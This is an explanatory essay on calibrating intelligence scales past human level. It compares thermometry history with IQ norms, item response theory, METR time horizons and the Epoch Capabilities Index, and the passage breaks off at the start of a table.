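# Whether current AI systems can serve as calibration points for measuring intelligence beyond human level

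## What does it take to calibrate a scale of intelligence?

Calibrating a scale means assigning fixed values to a few reference points, called calibration points or anchors, and measuring everything else against them. The Celsius scale was originally anchored to melting ice and boiling water. Intelligence scales have nearly always used people as anchors, as when an IQ score places a person within a population. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to use AI models instead. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI set Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 on its index of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

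Suppose a future system beats every person and every present model on all the tests behind such an index, and scores 350. The score might mean only that the system ranks above the rest. Or it might mean that the system's lead over GPT-5 is ten times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or that the system is more than twice as intelligent as GPT-5. A reader might also hope to learn from the score what the system can do, such as whether it could design a vaccine. Epoch AI warns against interpreting any score by itself and allows only comparisons between models. Which comparisons make sense depends on the kind of scale and on what fixes the scale besides its anchors.

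### Kinds of scale and kinds of score

The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by which changes can be made to all the numbers without losing the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, any change that keeps the order is allowed, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 50, 51. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard examples, and a formula of the form x′ = ax + b converts one to the other. The conversion changes ratios, so it makes no sense to call 20 °C (68 °F) twice as warm as 10 °C (50 °F). A ratio scale, such as length or absolute temperature, has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication by a constant, as in converting inches to feet.

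The three comparative readings of 350 need an ordinal, an interval and a ratio scale respectively. Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and he saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the human attributes psychologists measure vary little compared with their size. That reasoning holds for a population of people, but much less well for a scale that has to cover both a feeble early language model and a system beyond the best human. Stevens's scheme also has critics among statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson, who objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* to its use as a guide to data analysis and to the design of statistical software. The argument here relies only on the narrower point that some statements remain true when the scale is relabelled and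 others do not.

None of the three readings would show what the system can do. That requires a second distinction, which the psychologist Robert Glaser drew in 1963. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article by the testing specialist James Popham for ASCD, an American association of educators, recounts how Glaser came to it. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees. Such norm-referenced scores work well for filling a limited number of places. Later he worked on teaching materials so thoroughly revised that nearly every student ended near the top of the test, which made comparing their scores pointless. Glaser proposed using criterion-referenced scores instead, which are interpreted against a defined body of skill or knowledge.

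Popham gives the example of a test on 250 hard-to-spell words. A student who can spell 90% of them has a criterion-referenced result that stays the same whoever else takes the test. The student's norm-referenced result is a percentile, which could be the 30th, the 78th or the 98th depending on the other test-takers. Popham adds that these labels should describe interpretations rather than tests, since one set of answers can support both kinds of interpretation.

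A norm-referenced scale for AI can use a population of models instead of people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, regard such a population as a very volatile reference point because the models change so fast. A criterion-referenced scale avoids this problem, but someone has to write down the equivalent of the 250 words, which is harder for abilities nobody has seen yet.

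### The logistic curve and saturation

Most attempts to put AI models and tests on one scale borrow from item response theory, a family of statistical models that, as Epoch AI explains, came out of educational testing, where students who had sat different exams had to be compared. An item is a single question or task. The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale, and connects them by an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

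P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the probability that the test-taker gets the item right, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The slope a sets how strongly success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. When a is large, a test-taker whose ability is slightly above the item's difficulty is almost certain to succeed.

On an item of difficulty 2 with a slope of 1, a test-taker of ability 2 has a 50% chance of success, because the gap between ability and difficulty is zero and the odds are exp(0), or 1. Difficulty is thus the ability at which half the answers are right. On the same item, the probability of success is 27% at ability 1, 73% at ability 3 and 88% at ability 4. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.718.

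*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test their models. Here the curve gives a model's score on a benchmark, and a score of 50% means that the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The curve also shows why tests become less useful as systems improve. If two systems with abilities 7 and 9 answer 200 items of difficulty 2, their expected scores are 99.3% and 99.9%, a difference of about one answer. On the same test, systems with abilities 2 and 4, which are just as far apart, would differ by 38 percentage points. A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates strong systems. A couple of mistakes in the answer key would then be enough to hide the gap between 7 and 9. Ho and colleagues observe that most AI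 benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a very hard test cannot separate weak systems either.

The remedy is a harder test, connected to the old one through systems that have taken both. Psychometricians call this linking. It requires systems that get some questions right on the new test but don't get everything right on the old one.

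### Three jobs for a reference system

Success rates alone do not determine the numbers on such a scale. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the gaps between abilities and difficulties. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten also changes nothing. A reference system can therefore first be used to fix the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Assigning values to two models would work just as well. Such choices can be inconvenient but not false, because they are conventions, like putting the melting point of ice at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit.

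Reference systems can also be used to check a measure. If a new index placed a model that everyone finds clumsy above one that everyone finds capable, we should conclude that something is wrong with the index. This check requires reference systems whose reputations do not come from the index itself. Ho and colleagues apply it when they note that their ranking broadly matches users' experience, with GPT-5 above OpenAI's earlier model o3. However, the check covers only systems that people already know how to rank, and it tests their order much better than the distances between them.

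The remaining step is to define a problem's difficulty by what it demands of some reference system. Romero and colleagues use people as the reference and base difficulty on the share of the world's population that would succeed. On a scale with base 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a problem that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. A computer or an AI model could replace the population and serve as the scale's reference machine. The choice of machine matters more than the choice of zero, because a different machine may change which problems count as hard and so reorder them, whereas a different zero shifts every reading by the same amount.

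### How thermometry got past its fixed points

Temperature is the best-documented case of a scale that people extended far beyond its fixed points. Two fixed points define the scale between them if the instrument responds steadily across that range. In 1889 an international conference adopted such a scale, using a hydrogen gas thermometer and the ice and steam points at 0 °C and 100 °C. Outside its working range, an instrument may give wrong readings with no sign of a fault. In Siberia in the 1730s or early 1740s, the naturalist Johann Gmelin read −120 °F from a mercury thermometer and took this for the air temperature. But mercury freezes at about −40 °F, and the mercury in his thermometer had frozen and shrunk.

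Mercury boils at furnace temperatures, so potters and metalworkers had no thermometer for their furnaces. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood introduced one in 1782. Clay shrinks permanently when fired, so he put small clay pieces into the furnace, let them cool, and slid them into a tapering brass gauge. The further a piece went in, the hotter the fire had been. His scale ran from 0 degrees at red heat to 240, and at first it was not linked to the Fahrenheit scale.

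Wedgwood used a piece of silver to connect his clay thermometer to the mercury thermometer in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784). Silver expands with heat both in the range of mercury and at red heat, where the clay begins to shrink. He first measured the silver at 50 °F, in boiling water and at the boiling point of mercury, and found that one division of expansion corresponded to about 20 °F. He then heated silver and clay together in a large oven. The silver indicated 1,370 °F when the clay read 2¼ degrees, and 1,890 °F when it read 6¼. Four of his degrees therefore spanned 520 °F, or 130 °F each, and he applied this figure to the whole scale. He calculated that cast iron, which melted at 130 of his degrees, melted at 17,977 °F.

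The true figure is about 2,100 to 2,200 °F. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book of that name by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, set Wedgwood's results beside current values:

| Melting point | Wedgwood's degrees | Wedgwood's conversion (°F) | Current value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | about 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | about 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | about 1,948 |
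| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 2,100–2,190 |

The order of the melting points is also wrong, since copper melts at a higher temperature than silver or gold. One of the two readings used for the conversion was impossible too, because silver melts at about 1,763 °F and a solid piece of it cannot have been at 1,890 °F. The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau later cut the degree to about half its size, but that still put the melting point of cast iron at about 8,700 °F.

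Wedgwood's procedure was careful, and it rightly used an instrument that overlapped both scales to link them. But he assumed that silver keeps expanding at the same rate at red heat, and that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. He also extrapolated a calibration over four degrees to a point more than 120 degrees higher. The pyrometer was still useful. Embleton (2023), an archivist writing for the Royal Society, notes that Wedgwood kept using it in his own manufacture. A potter can repeat last week's firing by using a reproducible mark on the gauge, without knowing its value in Fahrenheit.

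Wedgwood's critics tried other methods, including measuring the expansion of platinum and the amount of ice that a hot object could melt. In a passage quoted in the NYU notes, Chang judges each of these about as poorly founded as Wedgwood's method and says that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

The International Temperature Scale of 1990 rests on something firmer. Up to the freezing point of silver, 961.78 °C, a platinum wire whose electrical resistance changes with heat serves for most of the range. Above that point, as McEvoy, Machin and Montag (2018), in *Fixed Points for Radiation Thermometry*, set out, the scale needs only one fixed point (silver, gold or copper) and Planck's radiation law. The law gives the brightness L of an ideal glowing body at a wavelength λ and an absolute temperature T. A laboratory compares the unknown body with one at the fixed point:

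L(T) / L(T_ref) = (exp(c₂ / (λ × T_ref)) − 1) / (exp(c₂ / (λ × T)) − 1)

Here T_ref is the temperature of the fixed point in kelvins and c₂ is a constant, 0.014388 metre-kelvins. In red light of 650 nanometres, a body at twice the absolute temperature of freezing silver is about 7,800 times as bright as the silver. An observer who measures that ratio can calculate the body's temperature without a second fixed point at the hot end of the scale.

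Extrapolation without a law of this quality has a poor record even in modern thermometry. The international temperature scale of 1927 used the platinum thermometer down to −190 °C, although its lowest calibration point was the boiling point of oxygen, −182.97 °C. *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* (Fellmuth, 2018) reports that the errors well below that point proved unacceptably large. The 1948 scale raised the lower limit to the calibration point.

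### Where the comparison may fail

Intelligence has no agreed law comparable to Planck's law for heat. The logistic curve is a modelling choice, though it too connects observations with a hidden quantity that has no upper limit. Ho and colleagues adopted it for its simplicity, and they acknowledge that a single number does not really capture what a model can do.

No amount of test data can show that this curve is the right one, either. If the slope is 1 and we replace every ability with A = exp(ability) and every difficulty with D = exp(difficulty), the formula becomes P(success) = A / (A + D). Its predictions are the same for every item, but the evenly spaced abilities 2, 3 and 4 become 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. Systems keep the same order under both formulas, but the claim that a future system is ahead of GPT-5 by ten times some earlier gap holds under only one of them.

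Physicists can avoid this problem in a way that intelligence researchers can't, because temperature has a meaning apart from any scale. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), a guide from the international bureau of weights and measures, ties the kelvin to energy through a constant of nature. With that definition, a laboratory can measure 2,800 K to within about 0.1 K without using any fixed point. It can also detect small errors in the fixed points themselves. Fellmuth estimates that the official value for the freezing point of silver is off by about 0.05 K, though it remains in force by convention. To say in the same sense that 150 is the wrong value for GPT-5, we would need some way to assess its intelligence without relying on a scale with assigned fixed points.

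The lack of a law does not necessarily rule out calibration. For a long time, thermometry progressed by checking whether different methods agreed. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C with an electrical thermometer that he had checked against an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that value. Separate measures of intelligence might support one another in the same way. But Pouillet could expose every instrument to the cold he was measuring, whereas no system far more intelligent than current ones exists yet to be tested.

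## Could human results alone carry the scale past human level?

People have advantages over AI models as reference points. Their abilities change slowly, psychologists have a century of their test results, and most readers have a fair idea of what people can do. Engineers still rate engines in horsepower, although engines have long been more powerful than horses. It would be convenient if units based on human performance also remained usable after machines surpass people. Whether they can depends on whether researchers use people's rank, the share of them who succeed at a task, or the time they need for it.

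### Rank and rarity

An IQ score restates a person's rank. The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a sample of people, ranks them by result and maps the ranks onto a bell curve, the normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who does better than 84% of the population is one standard deviation above the mean and therefore gets 115. Each further 15 points stands for a bigger jump in rarity:

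| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |

The top scorer among the roughly 8.2 billion people alive would be 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195. No norm exists beyond that point, so a system that outperformed everybody could get a higher score only by being ranked in an imaginary, larger population. If humanity were ten times as large, its top scorer would have an IQ of 200. An IQ of 350 would correspond to one person in about 10⁶², but that rarity doesn't measure how far ahead the system is or what it can do.

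In practice, the data stop at a much lower score. In a sample of 2,200 people, a common size for norming a major test, the top scorer is likely to have an IQ of around 150. Higher scores depend on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape where nobody has checked it.

Competitions extend the scale further because they draw on far more people. In 2026 a blogger used American competition results to build a "Math-IQ". For each competition stage, the blogger divided a US birth cohort of about 4.1 million by the number of students who reach that stage each year, then found the IQ that is equally rare. The upper stages are part of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual world championship for school students.

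| Stage | US students per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI system there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, an invitational exam | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Place on the Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect Olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu (2026) |

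The calculation treats everyone who never entered as weaker than everyone who qualified, and it counts a student who qualifies three years running three times. Quotas also distort it, because every country may send six students to the Olympiad. A place on the team of a country with ten times as many children would correspond to an IQ of 177 instead of 170. The IQ for a perfect score is based on about one American student getting a perfect score every two years. If only one did every five years, the IQ would be 180. These errors don't matter very much, because at this end of the bell curve even a large error in rarity changes the IQ by only a few points.

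The ceiling of 42 points is a more serious problem. A system that barely solved the last problem and one that solved all six in a second would both have a Math-IQ of 177, so the number is only a lower limit, as the blogger acknowledges. Harder problems would separate the two systems, but hardly any people would solve them, and without human scores there is no rarity to convert into an IQ. The scale therefore has no level for results such as AI's 2026 disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1939.

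Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose coarser ranks in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", covers every system that outperforms 100% of humans and has no subdivisions. The chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at that level, so the scheme cannot show which of them is stronger.

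A general system at the top level counts as artificial superintelligence, whether it narrowly beats the best specialists in every field or has abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals, which Morris and colleagues mention as a possibility. They intend the levels to help with assessing risks, and they expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge at the two highest levels. But because the scheme puts all superhuman systems at one level, it would not help a regulator tell which of two such systems was more dangerous.

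### The share of humanity that succeeds

Romero and colleagues start from the task, whereas a percentile describes the test-taker. They build on ADeLe, a set of published rubrics that describe what a question demands on each of 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge, and "volume", the amount of work. A language model applies the rubrics to give each question a criterion-referenced level from 0 to 5 or more on every dimension, without seeing anyone's answers.

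To connect these levels with people, Romero and colleagues convert the share p of the world population that would answer a question correctly into a level:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. At level 0 everybody succeeds, so the scale has a true zero, and Romero and colleagues regard it as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so p has to be estimated from narrower groups. The data include results from 15-year-olds in the international PISA study, younger pupils in a similar study called TIMSS, British adults aged 40 to 69, and volunteers who took the ICAR, a free reasoning test. About three-quarters of the people in the ICAR's original sample lived in the United States. Romero and colleagues give a language model a description of the group, a question and the group's success rate, and ask it to estimate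 the rate for the whole world. For example, 19% of pupils correctly answered a PISA question that required them to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The estimate for the world has to account for factors such as how many adults never learned the necessary mathematics or have forgotten it.

Romero and colleagues tested this method on a smaller step where they knew the right answer. Five language models received the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and estimated the rate for the full sample. The obvious alternative is to use no model at all and simply assume that the full sample does as well as the subgroup:

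| Test | Average error with a language model (percentage points) | Average error without one | Correlation with the true rates, with a model | Correlation without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On the ICAR, the language models cut the error by a third or more. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than the simple assumption, and all five were worse at telling which questions were harder. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, but about 0.02 for a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance and could improve with better models. But most of humanity lives outside the countries where it works, and there is no true worldwide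 rate to check the final step against.

To check whether the rubric levels match the estimated shares, Romero and colleagues averaged the empirical difficulty of the questions at each level on each dimension and drew a line through the averages. The slope gives the base for that dimension. If every dimension had base 10, as ADeLe assumes, all the slopes would be 1. The bases range from about 32 for volume and 17 for attention down to 5.1 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. At level 5, only one person in 33 million could solve a volume question, but almost one in three could solve a spatial question. Some of the lines also fit poorly, and the slope for understanding other minds was negative, probably because there were too few hard questions.

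These bases determine where the last human falls. If one person in 8.2 billion succeeds, L is the logarithm of 8.2 billion to the base B:

| Dimension | Base | Level of the last human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

With a common base of 10, the highest-scoring human would be at level 9.9 on every dimension. This would make the dimensions comparable, but it would not explain what level 11 means. By the formula, a level 11 question is one that one person in 100 billion could answer, and there are not that many people.

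Romero and colleagues compare their method to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length and then measuring other objects with it. The comparison shows that a unit based on humans doesn't have to be limited to the human range. But a builder can measure a tower by laying feet end to end, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for difficulty.

The formula suggests a way to extend the scale past human level using only human results. Suppose one person in ten can solve any given problem in a set of ten, and success on one problem is unrelated to success on the others. Then one person in ten billion can solve all ten, which puts the set at level 10, just above the top of the human range. In reality, people who solve one problem are more likely to solve the next, so the share who solve all ten would be far larger than one in ten billion. A system that solved the whole set might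 also just be very reliable at moderately hard problems, which is valuable but hardly what most people mean by superhuman intelligence.

The existing questions are little help in showing how difficulty behaves near the top. Many are multiple-choice, and with four options about a quarter of guesses will be right, so the success rate can hardly fall far below 25%, which is level 0.6 with base 10. Any claim about level 10 is an extrapolation, much like the one that led Wedgwood to overestimate the heat of his furnaces.

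A rubric could still describe a level above every human without mentioning a share of the population. For most dimensions, whoever wrote that description would need some idea of what superhuman knowledge or reasoning looks like. Volume is an exception because ADeLe defines it through the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for the task, and that time has no upper limit.

### Human working time

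The best-known measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, which no single benchmark could do. Models are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

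According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come mostly from paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They do the tasks as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then fits the logistic curve of item response theory to each model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the model's horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. The usual procedure estimates difficulty from the models' success rates instead.

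Time has a true zero, so ratios between task lengths are meaningful. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-2's horizon at two seconds and GPT-5's at about three hours, which makes GPT-5's tasks about 5,400 times as long, though not necessarily 5,400 times as hard for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. This difference can be seen only in the models' results, not in the human times.

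Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the point where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the suite contains few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. Before METR corrected an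 error in its model, the estimate was 14½ hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less might have made it 8 or 20 hours.

A March analysis by METR (2026) showed that the result also depended strongly on other choices. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the 12-hour horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. When the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change improved the model's record. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Enough long tasks that the model failed would constrain the curve.

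The human times are uncertain too. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, that could affect the doubling time too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

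In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

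Results from ordinary work also show that an hour of human work is not a fixed amount of difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon below four hours, even though METR had credited an older model with 12 hours. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different models and tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it, some of which also use Epoch AI's index, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. This criticism is stronger against the forecasts than against METR, which states that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that horizons vary widely between fields.

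METR can extend its scale by adding longer tasks, but they are expensive. It pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. Spending more does not produce a human time for a task that no professional completes, so a METR researcher estimates how long it would take. An estimate is reasonable for a large programming job, which competent people would finish eventually, but the only human figure for the Jacobian conjecture is 87 years without a solution.

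## How do present indexes use AI models as anchors?

A scale built by comparing AI models with one another, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), needs correct answers to mark the models against, but no data on how long humans take or how often they succeed. The ECI's method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper, in which Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing because most models had not taken every benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product with public code.

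### How shared models link separate tests

Models from different years often share no benchmark. An early Epoch AI table covers three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), a mock version of the AIME, and the much harder FrontierMath. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, while GPT-5 has scores only on the other two. But five models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, and these scores connect the two tests.

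Two imaginary tests, both with a slope of 1, illustrate the calculation. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, which puts it 2 units above the easy test and 2 units below the hard one. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one. If a new model scores 73% on the hard test, it is 1 unit above that test and 5 units above the old model, even though the old and new models were never given the same test.

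In practice, the slopes are also unknown. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope, and estimating that slope takes at least two linking models of different capability. A link is also less precise when the model's score on either benchmark is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4, for example, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. With a slope of 1, a score of 2% instead of 1% would have raised its estimated capability relative to the mock AIME's difficulty by 0.7 units, whereas a change from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimate by only 0.04.

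Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty strengthen such weak links. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores, then fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the remaining scores at once. They used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for single questions are often unavailable. One drawback of using averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

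### The missing zero and unit

The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 unknowns, but the scores can determine only 253 of them. Success rates alone cannot determine the other two, which are the scale's zero and unit. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, and more data would not fix it. The scale's direction is also undetermined, because reversing the sign of every capability, difficulty and slope would put the best models at the bottom without changing any predicted score.

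Two conventions close the gap. In the paper, WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 supplies the zero and its slope of 1 supplies the unit. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The index instead assigns values to these two models and converts any other capability C with a straight line:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

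With the paper's figures, one of the original units is worth 20 / 0.84, or 23.8 ECI points. The converted values come close to the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, after it had added many models and benchmarks:

| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI points | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
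| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 133.8 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The anchors' scores match by definition, but the other four models' scores were free to change, and none moved by more than about a point. Ho and colleagues also replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks, and their estimates changed very little. The choice of benchmarks to include matters more. When they repeated the analysis with 100 random selections of benchmarks, most estimates of the best models' yearly progress fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units, or about 10 to 15 ECI points.

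### The current version of the index

By late 2026 the index had grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes two corrections to the scores. If random guessing can get some answers right, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. If a benchmark has known errors, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the best achievable one counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems below the top tier, so a score of 27% on those problems becomes 27 / 57, or 47%.

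Epoch AI has also replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The new procedure produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are all plausible given the scores, instead of a single best set. A model's ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

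To judge which sets are plausible, the procedure needs an assumption about how far real scores stray from the curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range between 0 and 1, with this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2 × σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the score that the logistic curve predicts and σ is the benchmark's typical scatter at a predicted score of 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the scatter shrinks to 6 points at a predicted score of 90% and to 2 points at 99%. But the curve flattens faster than the scatter shrinks, so a single score near 99% leaves a range of possible capabilities about five times as wide as the range for a score near 50%.

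A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its corrected scores lie between 10% and 90%. Qualifying models also keep their scores outside that range. A system that scored above 90% on every benchmark would have no ECI until someone added harder benchmarks.

During the fit, the procedure sets a temporary zero by making the difficulties add up to zero, and a temporary unit by making the geometric mean of the slopes 1. The formula above then converts each plausible set separately, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 in every set. The two anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

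The effect is clearest for models close to an anchor. In a mid-2026 table, Epoch AI still gave GPT-5 an interval of 147.3 to 156.3 and the very similar GPT-5.1 one of 147.2 to 156.2. In the September data, GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed, and GPT-5.1's has shrunk to 148.6 to 150.8. Much of the earlier uncertainty was about where the whole group of models belonged on the scale, and fixing GPT-5's score removes that part. It does not make GPT-5's test results more accurate. If they happen to overstate its ability, the distance between the anchors is too large, which distorts the unit for every other model.

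### Reading a score of 174

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Fable 5.2's score is 24 points above GPT-5's, or 1.2 times the distance between the two anchors. Because the scale's zero is a convention, this does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

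The 24 points are uncertain. The September interval for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with an ECI of 162.5, was 159.3 to 165.8. A score further from the anchors is unlikely to be much more precise.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the logistic formula, this has an exact meaning: on a given benchmark, 10 points always multiply the odds of success by the same factor. The factor differs between benchmarks, as two with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks and has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles and has a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

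| Benchmark | ECI 130 | ECI 150 | ECI 174 |
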